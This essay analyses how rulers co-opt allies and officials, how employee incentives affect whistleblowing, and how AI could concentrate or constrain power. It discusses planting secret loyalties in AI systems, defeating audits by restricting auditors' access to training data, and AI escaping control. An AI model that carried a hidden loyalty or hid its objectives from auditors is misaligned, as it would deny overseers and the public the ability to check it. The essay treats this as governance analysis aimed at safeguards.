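Desai and colleagues tested the bargain on 80 non-democracies between 1975 and 1999. They measured governments' non-tax income rather than oil exports, because exports don't show how much of the money reaches the state. Where this income was twice as high, welfare spending per person was about 15 percent higher. Political rights were also weaker, but only by about 1 percent of the range between the least and most democratic scores.

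When Desai and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between countries, the result for political rights was no longer statistically significant, and the association with welfare spending shrank by more than half. They caution that this kind of test can miss real effects if conditions within each country change little. Contrary to the model's prediction that rulers in greater danger would offer both more money and more rights, less stable regimes allowed more rights but spent less on welfare, perhaps because they had less to spend. The study supports the idea that rulers with money of their own spend more on their people, but gives only weak evidence that people give up rights in exchange.

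### Who can make a ruler keep his word?

A commitment problem arises when people don't believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, describe how it arises between a dictator and his allies:

1. The dictator promises his allies a share of the benefits of ruling.
2. Each year he sees how large the benefits are, reports this to his allies and pays them.
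3. If he pays less than he promised, they can join a challenger.
4. If enough of them do so, he falls. Otherwise he punishes the rebels and replaces them.

The dictator pays only because of the threat in the third step, and that threat weakens as he gains power of his own. Suppose a government needs 60 percent of the power in a country to survive. The table shows how many of his allies would have to desert him to replace his government with a rival.

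| Power the dictator controls himself | Power he needs from allies | Share of his allies who must desert to remove him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

If the ruler controlled more than 40 percent himself, nobody could form a government without him. At 50 percent he would still need some allies, but they could no longer replace him. AI systems that obeyed him personally could put him in this position long before they could do all his allies' work.

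Patience can also keep a dictator honest, because a rebellion would cost him future benefits. Let m be the share of benefits he has promised, g the chance that a year is good enough for there to be anything to share, and q the chance that he falls if he breaks his word. In the version of the model where allies can see what there is to share, he keeps his promise only if he values next year's benefits, compared with this year's, at no less than

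m / (m + gq(1 − m)).

Suppose a dictator has promised 30 percent and four years in five are good. If breaking his word carries a 50 percent risk of losing power, he keeps it as long as he values next year at least 52 percent as much as this one. If the risk is 5 percent, he must value next year at least 91 percent as much. If there is no risk, he breaks his word however much he values next year.

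Councils and legislatures help because they let a dictator's allies see how much there is to share. Without them, he can claim it was a bad year and keep everything. So his allies must threaten to rebel whenever he claims a bad year, even if he is telling the truth. But these bodies don't work unless the allies can still threaten him. Stalin left the Politburo's formal rules almost unchanged after the purges of the 1930s, but he decided who attended, often met them late at night and kept no records. When poor health took him away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year and restored regular procedures.

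Data on legislatures in dictatorships give this account mixed support. Boix and Svolik treat a country's dependence on a single export as a sign that its dictator can manage with fewer allies. They estimate that a dictator in such a country has about a 1 in 28 chance of creating a legislature in a given year, compared with 1 in 8 in a country with varied exports. But oil exports made no significant difference.

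### Why rulers hesitate to share power

Meng and colleagues distinguish power-sharing from a "pure spoils transfer", in which a ruler hands out benefits that he can easily take back. To share power, he must also give the other side a way to punish him if he breaks the deal. Saudi government jobs don't provide this, but appointing a rival as defence minister does, because a minister with troops can stage a coup if the ruler tries to cheat him.

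Courts and parliaments can also restrain a ruler, but only if ignoring them would already harm him. So rulers with weak institutions can't use them to prove their good faith. Sudan's army promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but no institution was strong enough to enforce the promise.

Some people can punish a ruler by withholding their money or skills. Medieval monarchs gave towns seats in parliament partly because merchants could easily hide their wealth from tax collectors. AI engineers can emigrate, and this threat may protect them for as long as a ruler can't replace them.

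A ruler who gives a rival the means to defend a deal also makes it easier for the rival to overthrow him. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among three warring factions. The defence minister turned his troops on the government and had defeated it by 1982.

An example shows why a ruler may prefer a war to a deal. Suppose power is worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of that, and the opposition has a 40 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 48 to the ruler and 32 to the opposition, so both would do better to divide the 100 peacefully, with 60 for the ruler and 40 for the opposition. But the opposition won't believe this offer unless it gets some of the army, which would raise its chance of winning to 70 percent. War would then be worth 56 to it, so it would demand at least 56, leaving the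 ruler with no more than 44, which is less than the 48 he can expect from fighting now.

Both sides would gain if the opposition could credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but its promise is as hard to believe as the ruler's.

The same danger would arise if a ruler shared AI, because a minister who owned and guarded her own data centre could use it against him. Medieval kings who were short of coin paid their supporters in land, and Paine notes that this created hereditary nobles with wealth and armies of their own. A cautious ruler would therefore keep the data centres and give ministers accounts that he could close.

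### Promises to people who can't rebel

People who can no longer put pressure on a ruler by rebelling, striking or leaving cannot make him keep his promises. He might still keep them out of kindness, or to protect his reputation with people he will need later, but that reputation matters little if he won't need anybody's help again.

An engineer who expects AI to replace her in two years should ask for her money now and keep it where the ruler can't reach it. But the ruler will want to pay in instalments, because he loses his leverage over her once she has the money. Rewards that he can withdraw give him the most control, but his supporters have the least reason to count on them.

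AI companies' promises to the public raise the same difficulty. OpenAI limited its investors' returns and promised that profits above the limit would go to its nonprofit parent for the benefit of humanity. *The Intelligence Curse* describes OpenAI's effort to remove the limit, which succeeded in October 2025. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions before allowing the change. Their legal power over OpenAI let them influence the new terms, but they didn't preserve the original promise.

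### Could AI enforce the agreement?

AI might provide an enforcer human rulers have never had. In *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. Engineers can copy digital information without error and store the copies in many places, so the institution would not drift from its purpose as officials retired and died. It could also apply its founding agreement to situations its founders had not foreseen. If the world's main powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, perhaps nobody else could overturn the agreement.

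Such a system could solve the problem in the example of the ruler who prefers war. If it used force only when one side broke the deal, the opposition wouldn't need part of the army, and its chance of winning a war would stay at 40 percent. Both sides could then accept the 60–40 split.

The agreement would be only as secure as the system, which several groups might be able to undermine. The developers could give it a secret loyalty. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if one company were far ahead, its own systems might be the only ones capable of checking its work. Technicians with access to the data centres could shut the system down or install another. Officials could feed the system false information without altering it. If it had to pay citizens a fifth of the state's income, for instance, they could understate that income, as the dictator does in Boix and Svolik's model.

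The parties could make tampering harder by requiring everyone's consent for any change and keeping copies of the system in several countries. But a ruler with a separate army of loyal machines could still ignore the system's decisions. For the agreement to bind him, he would have to give up the ability to overrule it, and he has little reason to do that unless somebody can still threaten him. AI could therefore make an agreement outlast the threat that produced it, but people who had already lost their leverage could not force a ruler to accept one.

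The rulers themselves might be the first to use such a system. Ten people who jointly controlled advanced AI could have it guarantee each member's share, so that none needed to fear the other nine. Insiders have removed most of the dictators who lost power by force or under pressure, and a reliable guarantee would take away one of the main reasons insiders do this. People outside the group would then have less reason to hope that its members would turn against each other.

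## Can employees and officials be relied on to refuse?

If the members of a ruling group had no reason to turn on one another, everyone else would depend on the people who carry out the group's decisions. Many safeguards rely on these people objecting. For example, an engineer might refuse to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, or an official might tell a journalist about it.

Refusing stops an order only if the leader can't find anyone else to carry it out. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations were more effective as a warning to the public, whose outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

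One person is enough to warn others about a plan. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do, and that generous pay would cut this to 0.5 percent. The table shows the chance that at least one of them exposes it.

| People who know | Without generous pay | With generous pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

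Pay protects a secret fairly well among ten people but hardly at all among 1,000. Leaders would therefore do better to limit who knows, which gets easier as AI replaces laboratory staff. This calculation probably overestimates the chance that someone in a large group will expose the secret, because people take cues from one another. An engineer whose colleagues all seem untroubled may decide that she has misunderstood.

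### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. The companies themselves revealed about 30 percent, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the rest, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7 percent.

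Dyck and colleagues doubt that many frauds could happen without several employees knowing, yet someone other than an employee exposed five out of six of the frauds in their data. The data leave out frauds that nobody exposed, and including them would make employees look worse. The data also leave out frauds that companies stopped early, perhaps because an employee complained.

Roughly four in ten of the employees who spoke up hid their names. Of those who didn't, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had to accept very different duties.

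Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where companies do a lot of business with the government, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was, although fewer than 30 of the cases involved an employee. Rewards may also attract weak claims. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30 percent of the False Claims Act lawsuits they studied ended in a settlement.

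Legal protection without a reward had no visible effect. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees more protection against dismissal for reporting fraud, but the share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18 to 13 percent. The fall may be due to chance, since there were so few cases. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little consolation if colleagues shun you and nobody promotes you.

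### Stock options and silence

If money can persuade people to speak, it might also persuade them to stay silent. A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose that price is $20 and the shares trade at $30, so she could make $10 on each option. In the study of 216 frauds, share prices fell by an average of about 20 percent in the two days around the exposure. A fall of that size would take her company's shares to $24 and reduce her gain to $4, a 60 percent loss compared with 20 percent for a shareholder.

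In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) tested whether companies use options this way. They compared 663 companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with large companies that didn't. While they were allegedly misreporting, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, against 1.62 percent at the comparison companies. Among the accused, the figure was 2.44 percent where no employee blew the whistle and 1.37 percent where one did. According to Fortune (2017), option grants fell by 32 percent once the misreporting stopped.

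Rajgopal concluded from this that even a small increase in such incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing (AthensCEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School*, 2016). But Richard Sloan, in a published *Discussion of* the study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for further research to rule out other explanations.

A link between stock options and unreported fraud could have several explanations. Fast-growing companies often pay in options because they are short of cash, and they may also be under more pressure to exaggerate their profits. Employees with many options may also report less because they like their employer more. *When Employees Speak Up*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that former employees are more likely to become witnesses in fraud lawsuits against companies with low employee satisfaction. Options probably discourage some people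 from reporting, since they would lose money by it, but the link doesn't show that managers granted them for that reason.

### OpenAI's letter and its exit agreements

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the company's chief executive, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, explaining only that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Within a few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned the same week, and most of the directors left.

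When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after he came back.

Money gave the staff a motive, but other motives also fit the facts. Many of them admired Altman, the board never told them what he had done, and they had reason to fear that the company would collapse. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so the threat to leave was easy to make. Once most people had signed, those who hadn't were easy to notice. Data on whether the employees with the most shares to sell signed first would help separate these explanations, but nobody has published any.

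Whatever the employees' motives, the OpenAI board's legal power was useless without their support. Altman didn't have to bribe anyone, because employees paid in shares already had a reason to side with him against the board that was meant to restrain him.

OpenAI's exit agreements are a much clearer case. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

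Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The agreements may have kept some of them quiet until then, though the scandal also made it a good time to speak.

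### Telling co-optation from good pay

High pay and loyal staff are common in successful companies, so they aren't evidence of co-optation in themselves. A better test is whether leaders can choose who gets a benefit, whether they can take it back, and whether recipients must stay silent to keep it.

| Benefit | Can leaders choose who gets it? | Can they take it back? | Does it depend on silence? |
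|---|---|---|---|
| Options at companies that misreported | Yes | Usually only those that haven't vested | Not openly, but exposing the fraud would make them worth less |
| OpenAI's share sale in 2023 | To some extent | Yes, until the sale | No |
| OpenAI's equity under the old exit agreements | Yes | Yes, even after employees had earned it | Yes |
| Anthropic's shares since its listing | Yes, when it grants them | Usually only those that haven't vested | No public sign of it |

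Only the exit agreements clearly pass all three parts of the test. But the test is for deliberate control, and a benefit that fails it can still change what people do. The share sale didn't depend on silence, yet it gave hundreds of employees a financial interest in defeating the board.

### Rich and worried in 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 created an unusual group of very rich people, many of whom are publicly alarmed by their own industry. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the average employee's stake at over $40 million, excluding the founders' much larger holdings. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 staff hold more than $10 million each.

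If the share price fell, these holdings would lose a smaller share of their value than the options in the earlier example. Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees can buy shares under their options at an average of $2.91, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. If the price fell by 20 percent, such an option would lose about 21 percent of its value, rather than 60 percent. An employee with a $40 million stake would still lose about $8 million.

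Wealth can also make it easier for employees to refuse an order, because they can afford to leave. *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (IANS, 2026) reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day of trading. On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo was already asking how many would leave, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

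Some staff spoke up before they could sell their shares. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that, unlike with earlier resignations, important people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

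Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his colleagues' agreement with his warning are a weaker test of employees' independence than they look. Coxon had been there for only four months (Galloway, 2026, *Oppenheimer, Inc*), so he may have had little vested equity to lose, though he gave up whatever he would have earned by staying. His colleagues weren't defying their employer for long, because within days the heads of the leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). It is much easier for employees to agree with a warning that their chief executive also gives than to report him.

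Five days after Anthropic's listing, stronger evidence emerged that money hadn't silenced everybody. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

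Two dozen sources are a small fraction of thousands of staff, and talking to a reporter in confidence is very different from refusing to train a model. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an industry struggling to turn its warnings into action. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may stay because she hopes to make it safer, or because she expects a less careful person to replace her. Her shares give her another reason to stay, and she may not know how much they influence her.

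Google employees have tried to refuse work on government contracts, but the work continued. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took on the work. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, which those protests didn't stop. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the later protesters were fewer and had occupied offices.

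### Officials and their next jobs

Government officials can't own shares in the companies they regulate, at least not openly, but they can hope to work for them. Suppose an official sees a one-in-five chance of a job that would pay $500,000 a year more. That chance is worth $100,000 a year to her, even though the company hasn't spent anything or made her an offer. Hiring one official may also influence many others who hope to be next, as with opposition politicians and cabinet posts in Africa.

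Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. These patents tended to be of lower quality.

A 2015 study of 336 SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues, however, found that those who went on to private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, presumably to show how good they were, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. So the prospect of a better job can make officials tougher or softer, depending on whether employers want skilled opponents or favours. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when the senator left office, which suggests that connections are worth a great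 deal.

Officials have been moving into AI companies too. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. Companies have an honest reason to hire people who understand governments, and neither appointment shows that anyone did a favour while in office. But a company can choose whether to offer an official a future job, and can withdraw the offer at any time before she starts. If the job depends on how she behaves in office, that is usually impossible to prove, because nobody needs to say so.

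### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have tried to influence legislators more openly, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-linked super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic.

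Much of this spending was closer to punishment than to co-optation. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* reported in July that the industry's super PACs hoped to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. When Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

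The industry did no better in the general election. Its largest spending on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Money has little effect on who wins a safe seat, so spending it there looks like an attempt to earn goodwill from future members of Congress. The low share spent on contested races may also mean that the industry had become too unpopular to help anyone in a close one. Many of the candidates in safe seats presumably already agreed with their backers, in which case the money was at most patronage.

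No one can tell from election results how many legislators dropped a bill because they had seen what happened to Bores. Still, two rich networks with opposite aims are much less dangerous than one, because a politician attacked by one network can turn to the other. She would lose that protection if a single company pulled far ahead.

In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the present with America's Gilded Age, when railway and industrial barons bribed politicians to tolerate their monopolies. He cites an estimate that spending on American data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63 percent of GDP a year, compared with 2.24 percent for the railways between 1870 and 1890. Investment on this scale gives companies more reason to seek control of their regulators, as *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) also argues, but it isn't evidence that they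 succeed.

The comparison is also encouraging because, according to Zuckerman, later reformers introduced the secret ballot and ballot initiatives, which let citizens vote directly on a proposal. A majority of voters is far harder to buy than a few committee members. Stan reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night of the 2026 elections.

### What whistleblower law can't reach

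California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with power to investigate. Companies can't use contracts to prevent such reports, and the biggest developers must let staff report anonymously. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

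SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an AI acting without real human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. An engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might not be protected, because the model would still be under its developer's control. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report something illegal, but a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

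SB 53 also doesn't offer a reward. US securities law gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties, but only for reporting breaches of that law, such as misleading investors. Even a large reward might not sway the richest staff. In Dyck and colleagues' study, the three False Claims Act whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $46.7 million on average. That is several times what a typical Anthropic employee owns, but about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each, according to the estimate Cameron quotes. An employee who reported her company wouldn't lose her whole stake, but she might well lose the unvested part and her career.

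Civil servants' protections depend partly on people the president can remove. In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, and a court let the dismissal stand while the case continued.

Better laws could fix most of these gaps, but they would only help people who want to report something. Many researchers choose an AI company because they trust its leaders more than the leaders of rival companies. If the leaders they trust began to gather power that nobody could check, some of them might see that as the best outcome available and see no reason to report it.

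## Which rules would still work if key people were bought off?

Some employees will stay silent for money, and others because they trust their leaders, so a safeguard that depends on one brave person is weak. A ruler will find it harder to defeat a safeguard if he has to win over many people at once.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, proposes AI systems that obey the law, rules for using AI, oversight by several bodies, and AI supplied by several companies. Each proposal works only if somebody refuses to go along with the people trying to seize power, and a reward might change that person's mind.

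### Rules, laws and audits

AI companies write model specs, or constitutions, that describe how their systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. Davidson and colleagues want these documents to forbid AI from helping anyone bypass a company's security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. They also want limits in the contracts under which governments buy AI. A chief executive might be able to change a model spec alone, but both sides must agree to change a contract. This protects the public if the company and the government distrust each other, but not if they have made a deal. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that such contracts often bar the company from keeping data on how officials use its systems, so it may never learn that they have broken the terms.

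Davidson and colleagues also propose training military AI to refuse illegal orders, even from a commander who insists that they are legal. Human officers sometimes do this, as when various commanders refused orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024. AI trained this way could do the same, and nobody could tempt it with a promotion.

A ruler could instead reward the engineers who retrain the machines, the judges who decide what is legal or the legislators who write the law. If a bought legislature legalises an order, a machine built to follow the law will carry it out, but some soldiers would still refuse. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a leader with better AI advisers than anyone else could find a legal loophole that the machines would accept but no human soldier would take seriously. So they want to prevent any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage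 a coup. The limit on each person's control would have to be low, since ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Independent auditors could check AI systems for secret loyalties. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team without that access missed it. A company's leaders could therefore defeat an audit without bribing the auditors, by restricting what they see. If the company also chooses and pays its auditors, they have a reason not to complain about the restrictions.

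### How many people would a ruler have to buy?

Suppose a board of nine must approve any change to a country's military AI, and each member has a 60 percent chance of accepting a reward for voting yes. The ruler gets his way 73 percent of the time if a majority is enough, but only 1 percent of the time if the vote must be unanimous. This calculation assumes that the members decide independently, which they may not do if the ruler appointed them all. Requiring unanimity also lets any member block a sensible change, or demand a reward for allowing it.

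A ruler has to buy off fewer people when overseers must act to stop him than when they must act to let him continue. An American president can veto a bill that limits his use of AI, and 34 of the 100 senators are then enough to keep the veto in place. If his authority to use the AI expired every year unless Congress renewed it, he would need majorities in both houses each time. Forethought suggests such expiry dates, called sunset clauses, for any AI project that the government leads. The US Constitution has a similar rule for the army, which Congress can't fund for more than two years at a time. A dispute over renewal could leave the country without its defences, so legislators may renew the authority automatically.

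If a government buys AI from several companies, a ruler has to win over several sets of executives. But Davidson and colleagues point out that if those companies all build their products with one company's AI, that company could compromise all those products. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that a government may have a contractual right to replace its supplier but be unable to use it, because its data and software work only with that supplier's systems. "A contractual right that is technically impossible to exercise is not sovereignty," it argues. The ruler could also buy off every supplier with a profitable contract. Competition protects the public best if at least one company would gain by exposing the others.

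| Proposal | Whose refusal it depends on | How rewards could weaken it | What would help it hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for using AI | People who write and enforce model specs and contracts | The company and the government agree to relax the rules | Published rules that need a third party's consent to change |
| AI that follows the law | The AI systems, the people who train them, and those who make and interpret the law | The ruler wins over engineers, judges or legislators | Several bodies must approve retraining, and some acts stay forbidden whatever the legislature decides |
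| Audits for secret loyalties | Auditors and security staff | Auditors hope for more work from the company | Full access, and auditors whom the company doesn't choose |
| Oversight by several bodies | Legislators, judges, regulators and board members | The ruler buys enough of them to block action against him | Separate appointments, and powers that expire unless the bodies renew them |
| Supply from several companies | Executives of each company | Every supplier gets a share of the money | Separately developed systems that the government can really swap |

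Nobody has tested these safeguards against a ruler with advanced AI. But governments have been trying to limit what politicians can give away since the nineteenth century, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Taking jobs out of politicians' hands

In the 1870s, the party in power in the United States gave federal jobs to its supporters and expected them to campaign for it and give it part of their salaries in return. Maffucci (2026) recounts in *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* that an office-seeker whom President James Garfield had turned down assassinated him, which prompted the Pendleton Act of 1883. The act introduced fixed hiring rules for some federal jobs, protected the people in those jobs from political interference, and banned compulsory contributions to parties.

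Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, studied what this did to the Post Office, the largest federal agency. The act first covered 23 cities whose post offices had more than 50 workers, and an extension in 1893 brought the number to nearly 600. Using records from 2,319 cities from 1875 to 1905, they compared changes in the reformed post offices with changes elsewhere. They adjusted for office size because it determined which offices the reform covered. Delivery errors fell by 15 to 20 percent.

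The reform did little to change who worked for the postal service. But fewer workers left around presidential elections, when many had left before, and the service improved most in election years. Reformed cities also had fewer partisan newspapers, which suggests that local parties had become weaker. A clerk who no longer owes her job to a party can refuse to work for it, but a fall in delivery errors doesn't show whether she would also refuse a dangerous order.

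Politicians can often get around such reforms by using jobs the rules don't cover. The Pendleton Act exempted the customs service's top managers and lowest-paid staff. Research published by the Cato Institute found no improvement in the service's cost-effectiveness, and notes that the exemption gave customs offices a reason to hire more low-paid staff.

Brazil has the same problem today. Public bodies there fill about 70 percent of their jobs by competitive examination, but mayors have much more choice over the rest. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) used employment records from 1997 to 2014 to follow about two million local candidates and campaign donors. It compared supporters of the winning and losing parties in elections decided by less than 5 percentage points, where the result was largely luck.

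About 22.5 percent of the losers' supporters had public jobs, compared with about 33 percent of the winners' supporters. Most of the difference came from jobs that didn't require an examination, and the least competent supporters benefited most. People who had recently changed sides did about as well as long-standing supporters, so the same jobs could be used to co-opt opponents.

Britain closed this gap at the top of its colonial service. Until 1930, the minister for the colonies chose their governors himself. An independent board then began supervising appointments. Guo Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2017) covers all 456 governors of 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. (Xu also co-wrote the post office study, but is not the Xu who studied surveillance in China.) Ministers lasted about three years on average, so Xu could compare the same governor under a minister who shared his family ties,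 school or aristocratic background and under one who didn't.

Before 1930, governors earned 10 percent more when they were connected to the minister, because they got better colonies. They also raised 4 percent less revenue a year than when they held the same post without a connection, mainly because they granted more exemptions from trade taxes. Both differences disappeared after the reform. The world economy and other things also changed in the 1930s, but it is hard to see why those changes would have affected only connected governors.

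An agency that oversees AI would therefore need protection for its senior posts as well as its junior ones. The main objection is that elected leaders need the power to remove officials who obstruct them. Guo Xu told the American Economic Association that it may seem crazy if a president can't control people through hiring and firing, but he called that discretion "a double-edged sword" because politicians can abuse it.

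A government can also take away officials' job protections. In January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order to make officials who influence policy easier to dismiss. His administration expected it to cover about 50,000 people. Job protections also don't help officials whose posts disappear because AI can do the work.

### Secret votes

A bribe works better if the person who pays it can check that he got what he paid for. Before Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, landowners could see how their workers voted. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in 2008 that right-wing parties had done much better in places where many workers depended on landowners, and that this advantage disappeared after the reform.

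Voters can still give up their secrecy by publicly declaring whom they support. Brazil's electronic voting machines hide individual votes, but in a survey of poor rural households in the north-east, nearly half the respondents had publicly supported a candidate during the 2012 campaign by wearing stickers, painting their walls or carrying banners at rallies. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, explain that voters can use these declarations to prove their loyalty, because politicians can withhold favours from people who backed the loser. The declarations were more common where there had been less rain and people needed more help.

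Secret ballots also protect small committees less than electorates. A ruler could promise every member of a nine-person board $1 million if it approved his plan, without knowing how anyone voted. If the other eight are equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote decides the result 27 percent of the time, so voting yes is worth about $270,000 to her. In a national election, one vote almost never decides the result, so the same promise would give each voter little financial reason to vote yes.

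Legislators usually vote in public so that their constituents can judge them, but this also lets a briber check that they voted as agreed. A secret vote might therefore make sense for a few decisions, such as whether to remove a leader who has misused AI.

### Water cisterns in Brazil

People who don't need favours have less reason to support the politicians who grant them. Bobonis and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in 40 municipalities of Brazil's dry north-east, where many families relied on politicians for water, medicine and treatment.

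The researchers randomly divided 425 clusters of neighbouring households into two groups. In 189 clusters, all 615 participating households were due to get a concrete cistern that collected rain from the roof and held up to 16,000 litres. The 693 households in the other clusters got nothing from the trial. A non-governmental organisation built the cisterns, which cost about $1,000 each, and local politicians had no say in who received one.

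| Outcome | Effect of assigning households a cistern |
|---|---|
| Chance of asking a politician for a private favour | 3.0 percentage points lower (a 17% fall) |
| The same, among people who probably already exchanged support for favours | 10.9 points lower (a 38% fall) |
| Chance of voting for a mayor who was seeking re-election | 10.1 points lower |

Requests still fell when Bobonis and colleagues left out requests for water, so the drop wasn't only because people stopped asking for water. They measured votes without breaking ballot secrecy by asking people which voting machine they had used, then comparing machines in the same polling place that happened to serve different numbers of people from the cistern group. This estimate relies on vote totals from each machine, so it is less direct than the survey results.

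Many households in the comparison group got cisterns elsewhere because the federal government unexpectedly expanded its own programme. By late 2012, 67.5 percent of the households assigned a cistern had one, but so did 20.2 percent of the comparison group. The effect of owning a cistern may therefore be at least twice as large as the measured effect of being assigned one. The drought results are consistent with the cistern results. When rainfall was one standard deviation lower, people were 2.3 percentage points more likely to ask for favours.

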